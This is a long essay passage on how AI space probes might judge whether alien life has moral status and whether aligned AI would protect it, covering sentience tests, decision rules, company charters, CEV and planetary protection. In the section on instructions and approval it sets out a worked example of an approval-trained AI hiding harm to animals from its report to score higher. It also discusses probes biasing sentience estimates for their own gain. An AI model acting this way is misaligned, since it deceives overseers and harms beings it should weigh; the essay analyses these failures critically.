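The estimates so far have assumed it is obvious which beings an expansion could harm. An AI told to protect moral patients would need a theory of what makes something a moral patient and a way to tell whether something it encounters qualifies. Philosophers disagree about the theory, and the detection methods all come from studying life on Earth, where all known species are related.

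### What gives a being moral status

Persson (2012), in *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, applied the main theories of environmental ethics to alien life. Depending on the theory, we owe strong protection to every alien environment, even a lifeless one, or we owe alien life nothing.

*Biocentrism* gives moral status to everything alive. Cockell, in *The value of microorganisms*, bases the worth of microbes on conation, or striving. A bacterium that swims toward sugar behaves as if some outcomes were better for it than others, but Persson replies that moving in a direction is different from caring about the destination. Biocentrism is also hard to follow, since washing one's hands kills huge numbers of microbes. Cockell concedes in *Planetary protection* that an ethic for individual microbes can only be theoretical, though he extends their value to whole communities. Persson thinks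 a principle that nobody can follow is not an ethical principle. That objection matters less for a probe, which can spare an ocean full of microbes by staying away.

Persson prefers *sentientism*, which gives moral status only to sentient beings. He thinks ethics is about how our acts affect others in ways that matter to them, and nothing can matter to a being without experiences. A sentient robot, computer program or cloud would therefore have moral status, regardless of what it was made of. *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life* adds that it is hard to say what respecting a being's interests would mean if the being had no good or bad experiences.

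Philosophers also disagree about which experiences a being must have to matter morally. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) distinguishes broader views from the view that only experiences that feel good or bad count. The usual test case is a "Vulcan", a conscious being that never feels pleasure or pain. Suppose a probe is about to kill an alien Vulcan that has spent its life working on a mathematical proof. Anyone who thinks this would wrong the Vulcan must appeal to something besides pleasure and pain, such as its consciousness or its unfinished plans.

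If plans and preferences are enough for moral status, an unconscious machine with goals might also qualify, and it becomes hard to explain why a thermostat does not. *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status* lists sentience, autonomy and desires as possible psychological grounds of moral status and leaves open whether there are others.

Some people reserve moral status for humans, usually because of a trait such as reason or language. Persson points out that they would have to grant moral status to any alien with the same trait. They might also regret the rule if they met aliens so much more rational than humans that the aliens saw us as we see other animals.

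*Ecocentrism* extends moral status to species and ecosystems, and tolerates killing individuals that the system can spare. One version, land ethics, rests on kinship and shared community among living things on Earth, so it excludes any life that began independently.

The table applies these grounds to five kinds of alien.

| Ground of moral status | Microbe | Animal | Hive | Planet-wide organism | Machine |
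|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive | Yes | Yes | Each member, and the whole if it is itself an organism | Yes, as one life | Only if it counts as alive |
| Sentience | Almost certainly not | If it can feel | The members, the whole, both or neither | If it can feel | If it can feel |
| Agency or preferences | Only if simple striving is enough | If it wants things | The whole may have aims that no member has | If it pursues aims | If its aims are its own |
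| Reason | No | Usually not | Possibly the whole | Possibly | Possibly |
| Part in an ecosystem | Mainly through its species | Mainly through its species | Mainly through its species | Yes, as an ecosystem in itself | Usually not, even if conscious |

Knowing that something has moral status does not settle how much it counts. If every life counts equally, an organism as large as a planet has no stronger claim than one bacterium. A sentientist would instead ask how much suffering or pleasure the organism can feel, which may be even harder to find out than whether it is sentient.

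People can also have reason to protect something that is not a moral patient. In *A Philosophical Outlook on Potential Conflicts*, Persson distinguishes moral standing from *end value*, the value someone places on a thing for its own sake, as with an heirloom watch. He expects people to value any alien microbes in this way because they are alive and unlike anything on Earth. But this protects the microbes only while somebody values them. A misaligned AI that had outlived humanity might not value them at all, and even people who treasured the first ocean of alien microbes might care much less about the ten-billionth.

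### Why Earth's signs of sentience may fail

Scientists who suspect that an animal feels pain look at its behavior, anatomy and ancestry. A hermit crab that gets an electric shock is slower to leave a good shell than a poor one, as if it were weighing the pain against the value of the shell. It also has a nervous system and is distantly related to animals that almost everyone agrees can suffer. No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but together the pieces make a reasonable case that hermit crabs feel pain.

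Aliens would share no ancestor with us unless life had travelled between worlds, and their anatomy could also mislead us. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel report that the main elements of life on Earth alone allow about $10^{54}$ possible sets of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A limited search found thousands that were as good as ours on certain measures. Where sulfuric acid takes the place of water, carbon-based life might also make wide use of silicon.

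Neurons are probably not essential either, since bacteria, fungi and plants all send signals without them. Pober and Schwitzgebel think that a large organism with complex behavior would need a control system, made of cells or something like them, that carries signals around the body and changes its responses as the organism learns. A probe could look for this kind of system rather than specifically for a brain.

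Behavior is the most useful evidence left, but a probe has to recognize it. A creature in a very cold sea might take a year to pull away from an injury, and a probe that watched for a week would record no reaction. A probe could also mistake a simple reaction for feeling, since plants react to damage and few people think they feel it. A better test is whether the organism learns to avoid a new danger, or accepts some harm to get something it needs and changes its choice when the amount of harm changes. Some theories of consciousness treat flexible learning or an ability to represent oneself as crucial, so a probe could look for these as well.

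All these tests assume that the abilities that accompany sentience on Earth also do so elsewhere, and some of the tests could hurt the organism. Persson concludes that we would have to be extremely careful in judging whether an alien is sentient, but he does not think the difficulty is a reason to give up sentience as the standard. A doctor who cannot tell whether a paralysed patient is in pain still has good reason to care whether they are.

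### The Copernican argument

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) argues that we can reasonably assume that behaviorally sophisticated aliens are conscious without agreeing on a theory of consciousness. Such aliens are capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. This definition covers only behavior, so it does not assume that the aliens experience anything.

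Pober and Schwitzgebel begin by assuming that sophisticated aliens have evolved or will evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They call this extremely conservative, because the median estimate in one survey of the scientific literature was more than one technological civilization per galaxy. The assumption is less safe than that estimate suggests, since "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" found a substantial chance that we are alone. The number matters because if only one other such species ever existed, it would be no great coincidence for us to be the conscious one. An AI that had already met some sophisticated aliens would have better evidence that they were common.

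Schwitzgebel and Pober then borrow a principle from cosmology that we should not assume, without evidence, that we occupy a special position in the universe. Everything is unusual in some respect, so they limit the principle to properties that are special in a stronger sense. Any exact poker hand is improbable, but only a few, such as a royal flush, make people suspect cheating. Schwitzgebel and Pober think consciousness is special in this way because it matters so much, while having ten fingers is not. The principle also applies only when we compare ourselves with things whose consciousness is in doubt. We already know that we differ from lumps of coal, so it is no surprise that we stand out as conscious among objects that contain carbon.

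Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that humans would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of sophisticated species were, and less lucky if 20% were. This argument therefore shows at most that consciousness is not rare among such species.

To reach a conclusion about a particular alien, they add that any division between conscious and unconscious species should match some important difference between them. We should therefore presume that an alien is conscious if it shows no such difference from us. We could drop that presumption if, for instance, we found that the alien could not learn flexibly or that its insides were solid wood.

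The appeal to luck is the easiest step to attack. If the organisers of a lottery woke only the winners and asked them how common winning is, the winners should not be amazed that they won, because nobody else could have been asked. In the same way, perhaps only conscious beings can find themselves wondering about consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply by counting anything that behaves like an observer as an observer. An unconscious alien could write papers about its place in the universe, so it belongs in the comparison. A critic can answer that nobody could discover that they were the unconscious alien. Like the dispute over humanity's early date, this one is about whom to compare ourselves with.

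The philosopher Ned Block objects that close similarity to humans is the only sufficient ground for calling something else conscious. One argument for this is that no silicon chip could do everything a neuron does, since neurons also respond to blood flow, diffusing gases and slow changes inside the cell. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this point about neurons, but they say it shows only that *humanlike* consciousness may need humanlike cells, so an alien could still have another kind of consciousness.

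They also extend their argument to simpler creatures. If we have good reason to call a kind of animal on Earth conscious, we should expect similarly complex aliens to be conscious too. The animals on the ocean world would then be about as likely to have experiences as a worm or jellyfish with a comparable nervous system. That leaves plenty of doubt, but an AI couldn't dismiss them just for being alien. Consciousness alone does not guarantee sentience, as the Vulcan shows. Still, if an animal that evolved to avoid injury feels anything, some of what it feels is probably unpleasant.

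Machines need separate treatment. Schwitzgebel and Pober define a *consciousness mimic* as something whose signs of consciousness come from copying another system's signs for an audience, as when a toy says "hello". Language models first learn to match human writing, so their talk of feelings is poor evidence that they have any, although this doesn't prove that they have none. An alien probe would more likely be built to explore and to repair itself, so Schwitzgebel and Pober would tentatively give it the benefit of the doubt, though presumably not if it had learned to imitate human broadcasts. They disagree about how to treat present computer chips. Pober would assume that these chips cannot support consciousness until someone finds a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude machines because they run on them.

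### Could consciousness be an accident?

Soares considers aliens unlikely to be conscious because he thinks that consciousness arose through a fairly accidental feature of human evolution and that other species might become just as capable without it.

One thought experiment describes a time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets the universe unless they produce the result its owner wants. Seen from outside, it would achieve extraordinary things without ever thinking or feeling. Nobody can build such a machine, and evolution cannot reset the universe, so the example shows only that success does not logically require conscious experience.

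His example of a sneeze is more useful. Suppose that what mattered morally was silently telling oneself "I sneezed" after every sneeze. Dogs sneeze for the same reasons people do, but that would not be evidence that they tell themselves this. Likewise, an alien might flinch from injury for the same reasons we do without having whatever in our brains makes us feel pain when we flinch.

This weakens the inference from similar behavior to similar experience, because what separates conscious from unconscious species might not be visible from outside. But Soares did not publish the model of consciousness behind his odds, and he was far from sure of it. A detailed and well-supported model could overturn Schwitzgebel and Pober's assumption. Without one, their assumption seems a better starting point, though it hardly justifies near-certainty.

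The disagreement matters a great deal to how good an alien-run future would be, but much less to whether a probe should take apart an inhabited planet. Even at the lower of Soares's estimates, the probe would have a one-in-four chance of killing billions of conscious beings, which is an overwhelming reason to stop.

### Acting without knowing

Most alien life found during an expansion would not be building spacecraft, so the odds that it is sentient could be far lower than one in four. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo have each proposed ways to make decisions when sentience is this uncertain. Their proposals mainly concern animals and AI, but they also fit aliens.

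In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch calls something a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to identify what might harm the candidate and to design precautions. Something that falls short but might qualify after more research is an *investigation priority*. Birch wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk, as judged by panels of ordinary citizens. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022, which Van Belle cites, shows similar caution by covering octopuses and lobsters.

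Many alien organisms would probably be investigation priorities at first, because nobody would know what was bad for them. The citizen panels are a bigger problem, because a probe hundreds of light-years away could not wait for one to meet. Citizens would have to judge general cases before launch.

Sebo has defended weighing a being's interests by the probability that it has any. A being with a 10% chance of sentience would then get a tenth of the weight it would get if it were certainly sentient. To keep the approach manageable, a 2023 paper by Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long used one in a thousand as an example of a chance too high to neglect.

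### A worked example

Suppose a probe finds a slow network of chemical reactions in the porous rock of a small moon. Pulses take months to cross it, and when the probe repeats a disturbance, the response gets weaker, as if the network had learned to ignore it. The probe estimates a 10% chance that such a network could be sentient and, if it could, a 20% chance that this one has the right features. This gives a 2% chance that the network is sentient.

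A simple threshold rule protects anything whose chance of sentience reaches a fixed level. The probe would spare the moon under a 1% threshold but mine it under a 5% threshold, regardless of how badly the probe needs the metal. Birch's own test is less mechanical because it depends on the quality of the evidence and lets precautions vary with the risk.

An expected-value rule spares the network if

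$$pL > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that it is sentient, $L$ is the moral loss from destroying it if it is, and $C$ is the value given up by sparing it. Let $L$ be 1,000 units, so that $pL$ is 20. If there are asteroids nearby and using them instead loses only 1 unit, the probe should spare the moon. If the moon has the only accessible metal and leaving it alone loses 50 units, the probe should mine it. The rule acts like a threshold at $C/L$, which is 0.1% in the first case and 5% in the second.

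The probe may be able to study the network before deciding whether to mine. Suppose a thorough study would use up 2 units and reliably show whether the network was sentient. In the case without asteroids, the expected loss is 20 units from mining immediately and 50 from sparing the moon. Studying first has an expected loss of $2 + 0.02 \times 50 = 3$ units, because the probe gives up the metal only if it finds sentience. A real study would be less reliable, but even a much less reliable one could be worthwhile.

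Tiny probabilities can make this method unreliable. Suppose a dust cloud has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient and, if sentient, would contain $10^{20}$ minds, each with a moral weight of 1 unit. Its expected value is 100 million units, five million times the network's. If the probe could save only the cloud or the network, the rule would favour the cloud. But the decision would depend entirely on a guess, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-$10^{30}$ chance, and the smaller figure would give the cloud almost no weight.

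The probe could ignore any probability below one in a million. This would exclude the dust cloud from consideration, but the rule can fail badly when an AI repeats the same choice. If a billion worlds each have an independent one-in-ten-million chance of being sentient, the AI would ignore the risk at each one and destroy an expected hundred sentient worlds. It would do better to apply the cut-off to its whole policy rather than to each world.

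Birch's demand for a realistic possibility is another way to avoid this problem. There is some positive evidence that the network is sentient, because it responds and seems to adapt. There is no such evidence for the dust cloud, only the fact that nobody can rule it out. An AI could require positive evidence before weighing the chance of sentience against what it would give up. People would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, but speculation about trillions of invisible minds could no longer outweigh animals that the probe can see.

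### The two kinds of error

If a probe found fifty independent moons like this one, the expected number of sentient networks would be one. Sparing all fifty would be unnecessary in the other forty-nine cases. With asteroids nearby, sparing every moon would lose 50 units, while mining every moon would have an expected loss of 1,000. A rule that is wrong in most cases can still be right overall if one kind of error is much worse than the other.

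A probe that needlessly spares a moon can reverse that decision after another thousand years of study, but it cannot restore a network it has destroyed, whatever it later learns. Waiting usually loses little, since even a million-year delay would barely shrink the volume of space it could reach.

Irreversibility is a stronger reason to delay using a world than to give it up forever. Stars keep burning fuel while a probe waits, and permanently restricting every world that might have moral patients could waste resources that would have supported beings who are certainly sentient. If humans urgently needed a world's metal to survive, a needless delay could cause them irreversible harm.

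A probe also cannot assume that investigating a world is harmless. Tavares, Buckner and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, cite preliminary models in which even slight contamination at one place on Mars spreads across the planet. They argue that microbes deserve moral consideration and that "intelligence" should not be the test for it, since alien life may work in ways we would not notice. Contamination should worry even someone who gives microbes no moral status, because a probe that lands before it understands a world could wipe out other alien life while trying to find out whether it feels anything.

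### Should the AI be the judge?

A superintelligence would be better than any human at much of this work. It could model unfamiliar chemistry and observe one organism for ten thousand years. But developers could not easily train it to recognise sentience in aliens, because nobody has a set of correct answers, and its idea of sentience would come from people who had only studied life on Earth. Someone can check whether an AI has mistaken iron for nickel, but if it wrongly classifies a network as unable to feel, the error may never be discovered.

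If the AI needs metal, it would also benefit from assigning the ocean animals a low probability of sentience, and it could do so by choosing a slightly stricter theory. Van Belle suggests that a sentient superintelligence would probably protect beings whose sentience was unknown, but would also probably put its own needs above those of less sentient species. The first tendency would help the ocean animals and the second would harm them, though Van Belle acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for either.

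Copying a probe's software makes its mistakes more dangerous. In the example, the 10% chance that slow networks can be sentient comes from a judgement about theories of consciousness. If that judgement is wrong, a billion probes with the same software would repeat the error on every moon.

Designers could therefore trust the AI's measurements more than its conclusions, and require much stronger evidence to conclude that nothing there can suffer than to conclude that something might. They could also have a second AI, with no stake in the metal, check the first one's reasoning. This would help against wishful thinking, but if both AIs had learned about minds from the same human writing, they would probably overlook the same aliens.

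## Would an AI aligned with humans respect aliens by default?

An AI could recognize that the ocean animals can suffer and still mine their planet, because it could know about their suffering without caring about it. Whether an aligned AI would care depends on what its developers mean by "aligned". In the strict sense, an aligned AI's goals match what people would want on reflection, but nobody knows how to find that out. Developers therefore train AIs to follow instructions, earn human approval or live up to a written charter, and some theorists hope that a superintelligence could work out people's considered wishes. All these methods give humans some influence over the AI. Aliens can't rate its behavior, vote on its goals or stop paying for it, so their interests count only if a human or the AI takes them into account.

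### Instructions and approval

An AI that follows instructions will treat aliens as well as the people in charge ask it to. OpenAI's models work partly in this way, under a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. A probe that worked like this would have no ambitions of its own that could threaten the ocean world. But it would obey an order from its owners to mine the planet unless something higher in the chain protected the animals.

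Good assistants also act on wishes that people leave unstated. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on AI alignment from Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. A probe ordered to collect metal might likewise infer that its owners would be horrified to learn it had boiled an inhabited ocean. This protects the ocean's inhabitants only if the owners really would be horrified, since a probe that knew they wouldn't mind would start mining sooner than one that was unsure.

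Many AIs also learn from human ratings. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the AI for answers that the second model scores highly. Aliens can affect this process only through a rater who thinks of them, knows what the AI has done and objects. Users will complain if an AI treats them badly, but the ocean animals can't, so an error about them could last indefinitely.

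An AI rewarded for human approval can score higher by hiding harm. Suppose a rater gives 8 points to a plan that mines asteroids and 10 to one that gets cheaper metal from the ocean world, but takes off 50 if the plan visibly kills animals. Mining the ocean world openly scores −40. Mining it and leaving the animals out of the report scores 10, which is more than the 8 for mining asteroids. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warned of a related failure in which people press a reward button when an AI pleases them, and the AI ends up filling the solar system with records of reward.

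### What the company charters cover

Anthropic relies more heavily on a charter it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company asks its model Claude to weigh many considerations, including the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally. It takes a similar view of Claude itself, wanting neither to "overstate the likelihood of Claude's moral patienthood nor dismiss it out of hand" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

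This wording could cover an alien animal, even if nobody at Anthropic had aliens in mind, because it depends on moral status, not species or planet. But it is only one consideration among many, and Claude has to judge which beings qualify. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, so Claude could refuse to help people mine an inhabited world but shouldn't sabotage them if they went ahead without it.

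OpenAI's stated purpose focuses more on humans. When it announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI described its goal as models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers", as part of a mission to benefit all of humanity. That purpose gives a model no reason to harm aliens, but it gives the model a reason to consider their interests only if people care about them.

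Charters affect behavior. Testers split Anthropic's charter into 205 requirements and had an auditing AI try to provoke violations in multi-turn conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a violation rate of 1.9%, compared with about 15% for Sonnet 4, which had no special training on the charter. A clause about non-human beings is therefore likely to influence what Claude does in ordinary conversations, but these are very different from running a mine in another star system with no human nearby to check the work.

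### Can a charter move an AI beyond human interests?

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, tested whether a charter could make models give weight to civilizations beyond Earth. The "cosmic host" is Bostrom's name for the powerful beings whose preferences would set any cosmic norms, the rules of conduct that advanced civilizations may share. The project started with a 37-clause charter modelled on an early one from Anthropic. Six AI delegates, five representing ethical traditions such as Kantian ethics and one representing the cosmic host, proposed changes to each clause. The project then merged their proposals into new charters, including one based on a 10% chance that the host exists and one based on a 90% chance.

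The project then put the charters into the prompts of models from several companies and gave the models 30 moral dilemmas, each requiring a choice between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. With no charter, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put cosmic norms first 18% of the time. The 90% charter raised this to 35%, while the 10% charter lowered it by 15 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 favoured reducing suffering even without a charter, and the 90% charter made it choose cosmic norms less often. The table shows, in percentage points, how the same charter changed the choices of three Claude models. The changes do not always sum to zero because of rounding.

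| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

To test whether Gemini was only reacting to talk of aliens, the project wrote a charter that mentioned neither aliens nor human welfare and asked the model to choose policies that would work well if all similar agents adopted them. This charter raised Gemini 3 Pro's choice of cosmic norms by 25 points, more than the charter about the cosmic host did. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started out more focused on humans, but the abstract charter moved it by 26 points.

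In longer conversations, the models kept returning to human interests. The project asked one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 to be sympathetic to the cosmic host and another to criticise the idea, and the sympathetic copy gave up its position after just over twenty turns. Even Gemini, which was more willing to explore the idea, justified its boldest proposals by how they would help humanity survive.

For the ocean animals, however, the answer about suffering may matter more than the one about cosmic norms. Norms among powerful civilizations would help the animals only if those civilizations wanted them protected, but an AI that prioritized reducing suffering would have a direct reason not to boil them. In one dilemma where trillions of simulated minds were suffering, several models abandoned cosmic norms under the 90% charter because the charter also put preventing severe suffering above everything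 else. Opus 4.5 also moved mostly in this direction. An AI that prioritized reducing suffering would probably do little for microbes, though, and might decide for itself what to do with wild animals that suffer.

The results are rough. Most come from only three runs, and AI models wrote the dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. The charter was also only in the prompt, where its effect is limited by everything the model learned in training. Training a model on the same charter could have a much larger effect. Finally, the dilemmas forced a conflict between human welfare and other aims, but a probe could usually satisfy all of them by using nearby asteroids.

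### What tests on animals can show

Like aliens, animals can't rate an AI's answers, which makes them the nearest substitute for aliens. In 2025, Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested language models with 1,003 items about speciesism, meaning discrimination based on species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. On questionnaires they expressed slightly less speciesism than people, yet when they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. They also often helped justify harm to farmed animals while refusing to help justify harm to other animals.

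That last result suggests that the models had picked up human customs along with human principles. A pig and a dog have similar capacities to suffer, but people write about them very differently. No such customs exist for aliens yet, so an AI would have to rely on something more general. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental ability, because the models showed no preference for humans when a human and an animal had equal abilities, and tended to favour the animal when it was more capable. If an AI judged aliens the same way, alien civilizations would do fairly well, and the ocean animals, with their simple nervous systems, would do badly. Once a mining industry existed, people might also start to write about such creatures the way they now write about pigs.

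A second 2025 benchmark, AnimalHarmBench, contains 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones, covering 50 kinds of animal. AI judges decide whether each answer is likely to increase or reduce harm. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues, who built it, found significant differences between models and between kinds of animal. This suggests that developers' choices matter and that there is no single AI attitude to animals.

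Neither benchmark can show what an AI would do with an inhabited planet, because both mostly measure what models write. An AI can give a kind answer about an octopus without giving up anything for it. Good scores would also be weak evidence of how an AI would treat creatures that look and behave unlike anything in its training data. Bad scores are more informative, because a model that overlooks the suffering of fish, which people have studied for decades, is unlikely to do better with alien life.

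### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) comes closest to alignment in the strict sense. Yudkowsky proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence that people already knew how to aim at something complicated. The AI would predict what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky described four main changes to the people whose wishes it predicts:

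- They know more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so what he really wants is box B.
- They think faster, and so consider more arguments and find better plans.
- They are more the people they wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI does not count the wish to kill.
- They have grown up further together, so the prediction includes how people would influence one another.

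Yudkowsky wanted strength of feeling to count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. He also wanted ruling out a narrow range of futures to take less agreement than steering toward one. This would help aliens, because a ban on destroying inhabited worlds excludes only a small part of what humanity could do, and a determined minority might be enough to secure it. A programme to defend those worlds against other civilizations would need wider support.

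Only living humans supply the wishes. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. People who think mammals matter could be wrong, and if they are right, their own extrapolated wishes will protect the animals anyway. An extrapolated animal might also want something terrible, such as to rule over other suffering animals. The reasons for leaving out intelligent aliens are similar, except for an openly political one, which is that aliens aren't here to protest or withdraw their support from the project.

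That reason is hard to defend on moral grounds. Arbital includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, although they have no power over the project either, partly because ignoring powerless people would be unkind and partly because they will live in the future the AI creates. An alien civilization in the path of the probes will live in that future too. The better argument for leaving aliens out is that nobody knows whether they exist or what they want, but this works only if human wishes would lead the AI to consider them anyway. Some later proposals would include other sentient beings from the start.

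Arbital argues that a minority of animal-lovers could protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide everything else. In a simple version of this bargain, inhabited worlds are safe if

$$qs > (1-q)g$$

where $q$ is the fraction of people who care about the worlds, $s$ is how much each of them would lose if the AI destroyed them, and $g$ is how much each of the others would gain. If one person in twenty cares, the worlds are safe as long as $g$ is less than a nineteenth of $s$. Letting sunlight through to planets with animals would take less than a trillionth of all starlight by the earlier estimate, so $g$ should be tiny. Protecting every star with a planet where life could arise would take a tenth of all stars in the same example. The gain from using them would then be much larger, and fewer people would object.

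The bargain could also go wrong. Yudkowsky thought it was a real possibility that only 20% of people are kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them, because none of the voters would be among the victims. Aliens would be in the same position. He still refused to write a list of rights into the AI's starting goals, because he expected to get some of them wrong. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the result and switch the AI off.

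Arbital adds a check in which the result for humanity as a whole would be approved or rejected based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If it were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power to. It is unclear whether someone who respected all humans but ignored aliens would pass this test.

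Giving minorities more influence is also dangerous, a point Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that one randomly chosen person decides everything if negotiations fail, and that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If that hell has a value of −100 and a good future has a value of 1, the expected value of failure is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, slightly worse than no future at all. The 1% could then demand nearly everything in exchange for doing no harm. Any method that lets a few people protect the ocean world therefore also has to prevent people from gaining concessions by threatening to harm it.

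### Would reflection make people kinder to aliens?

One reason for hope is that many people already hold cosmopolitan values, and most people's selfish wants are limited. A person can use only so many houses, or even planets. If a millionth of the resources within reach would satisfy half of a person's goal, then by the earlier formula, giving up a tenth of all stars would reduce the goal's fulfillment by only about one ten-millionth. But a person who wants as many happy lives as possible has no such limit and would lose a tenth of what they value. Such people could be the greatest obstacle to protecting worlds where life has yet to arise, even though they may care a great deal about existing creatures.

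*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* argues that humans are mostly lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering when it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should reduce it. Factory farming fits this account, since people want cheap meat and few want pigs to suffer. A probe that could get its metal from a lifeless asteroid would have no comparable reason to harm the ocean animals.

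Still, people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and most of these animals live on factory farms. Laziness can also stop people from looking closely at what they harm. Vinding, in *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products*, describes experiments by Brock Bastian and colleagues, who found that people attribute weaker minds to animals they eat, and do so even more when they expect to eat meat soon. Vinding also cites a 2011 study in which Boyka Bratanova and colleagues told participants about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer. Few participants could have had a stake in eating tree kangaroos, so simply describing alien animals as a source of metal might have a similar effect.

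These findings count more heavily against some kinds of alignment than others. An AI trained on human approval would probably learn its raters' bias. CEV is supposed to remove the bias, since people who knew more would know what the animals felt. But more knowledge wouldn't remove it if people already understand the suffering and don't mind it. Nobody has observed a fully informed human, so the evidence has to come from history, which is mixed. Over the past two centuries, many countries have abolished slavery and passed laws against cruelty to animals. Factory farming also arose in that period, so people harmed far more animals even as their stated concern for them grew.

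Colonial history also suggests that distance makes moral reform harder to enforce. In 1542, after years of criticism from the friar Bartolomé de las Casas and others, the Spanish crown banned the enslavement of Indigenous Americans and tried to phase out the grants that gave settlers control of their labour. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce the laws, and the crown withdrew some of the main reforms. Reflection had some effect in Spain, but the people who profited lived an ocean away. AI probes might be more obedient than settlers, if copying preserved their goals. They also wouldn't need the inhabitants' labour. But if people on Earth changed their minds about how to treat aliens, new instructions would take a long time to reach the probes.

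Kind intentions could be harmful too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* opens with a quotation from an enthusiast who wants to carry life from star to star until forests grow on sterile worlds. An AI that carried out this wish might overrun native microbes with plants from Earth, and would create new wild animals that could suffer. The essay recommends a compromise in which people who worry about suffering accept space settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards. Aliens could benefit from this compromise, but only if it took them into account.

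### Whether caring settlers would lose the race

Even if most people wanted to spare inhabited worlds, the people who reached those worlds might not be typical. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, calls this the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse". If two groups compete for space, both may want to create happiness while only one minds causing suffering. That group expects some suffering for every unit of happiness it creates, a ratio Buhler calls its *disvalue penalty*, so it slows down to find safer methods or decides not to settle some places. The other group has a penalty of zero and no such reason to hold back. Over time it should end up with more of the territory, whether the two groups are factions on one planet or separate civilizations.

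One reply is that caring settlers could expand just as fast and act on their other values later. Instructions to be kind would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Since the reachable universe is finite, such a small delay would never grow large enough to matter. Buhler responds that a civilization cannot postpone some problems. It has to plan how to avoid wars before it meets its rivals, and before it makes billions of copies of the software that runs its probes, it has to find out whether that software can suffer.

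Protecting inhabited worlds can't be postponed either, because once settlers have mined a planet, it is too late to spare the animals in its oceans. How much this protection slows settlers depends on the rule they follow. Suppose that probes need 20 years to reach the next star and 80 years to build successors. If they had to study each system for a thousand years before building, every step would take 1,100 years instead of 100, and a careless rival would easily win. But if they could start building on a lifeless asteroid while they studied the planets, they would lose almost no time. Competition would therefore strongly favour people willing to expand over people who refuse, but it would put much less pressure on those who expand while leaving living planets alone.

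Buhler is deeply uncertain about how strong the curse is, and notes that it may begin before launch. People who worry most about suffering also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea, so the groups that build probes may include few of them. This makes it very important whose wishes an AI follows. If one AI carries out the wishes of all living people, those who would never join an expedition still influence what the probes do. If rival groups each launch an AI aligned only with themselves, the fate of the ocean animals depends on the values of whichever group reaches them first.

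## What planetary protection requires now and whom it protects

Humans already send machines to worlds that might have native life. Planetary protection is the only working set of rules that restricts those machines because of that possibility. It covers *forward contamination*, the transfer of Earth organisms to another world, and *backward contamination*, the transfer of alien organisms to Earth.

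### The treaty and the policy

The legal basis for planetary protection is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred states have joined. Article IX requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies so as to avoid "their harmful contamination" (United Nations, 2002). They must also prevent material brought from space from damaging Earth's environment. The treaty does not define "harmful", and lawyers usually take it to mean harm to another state's experiments or programmes. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.

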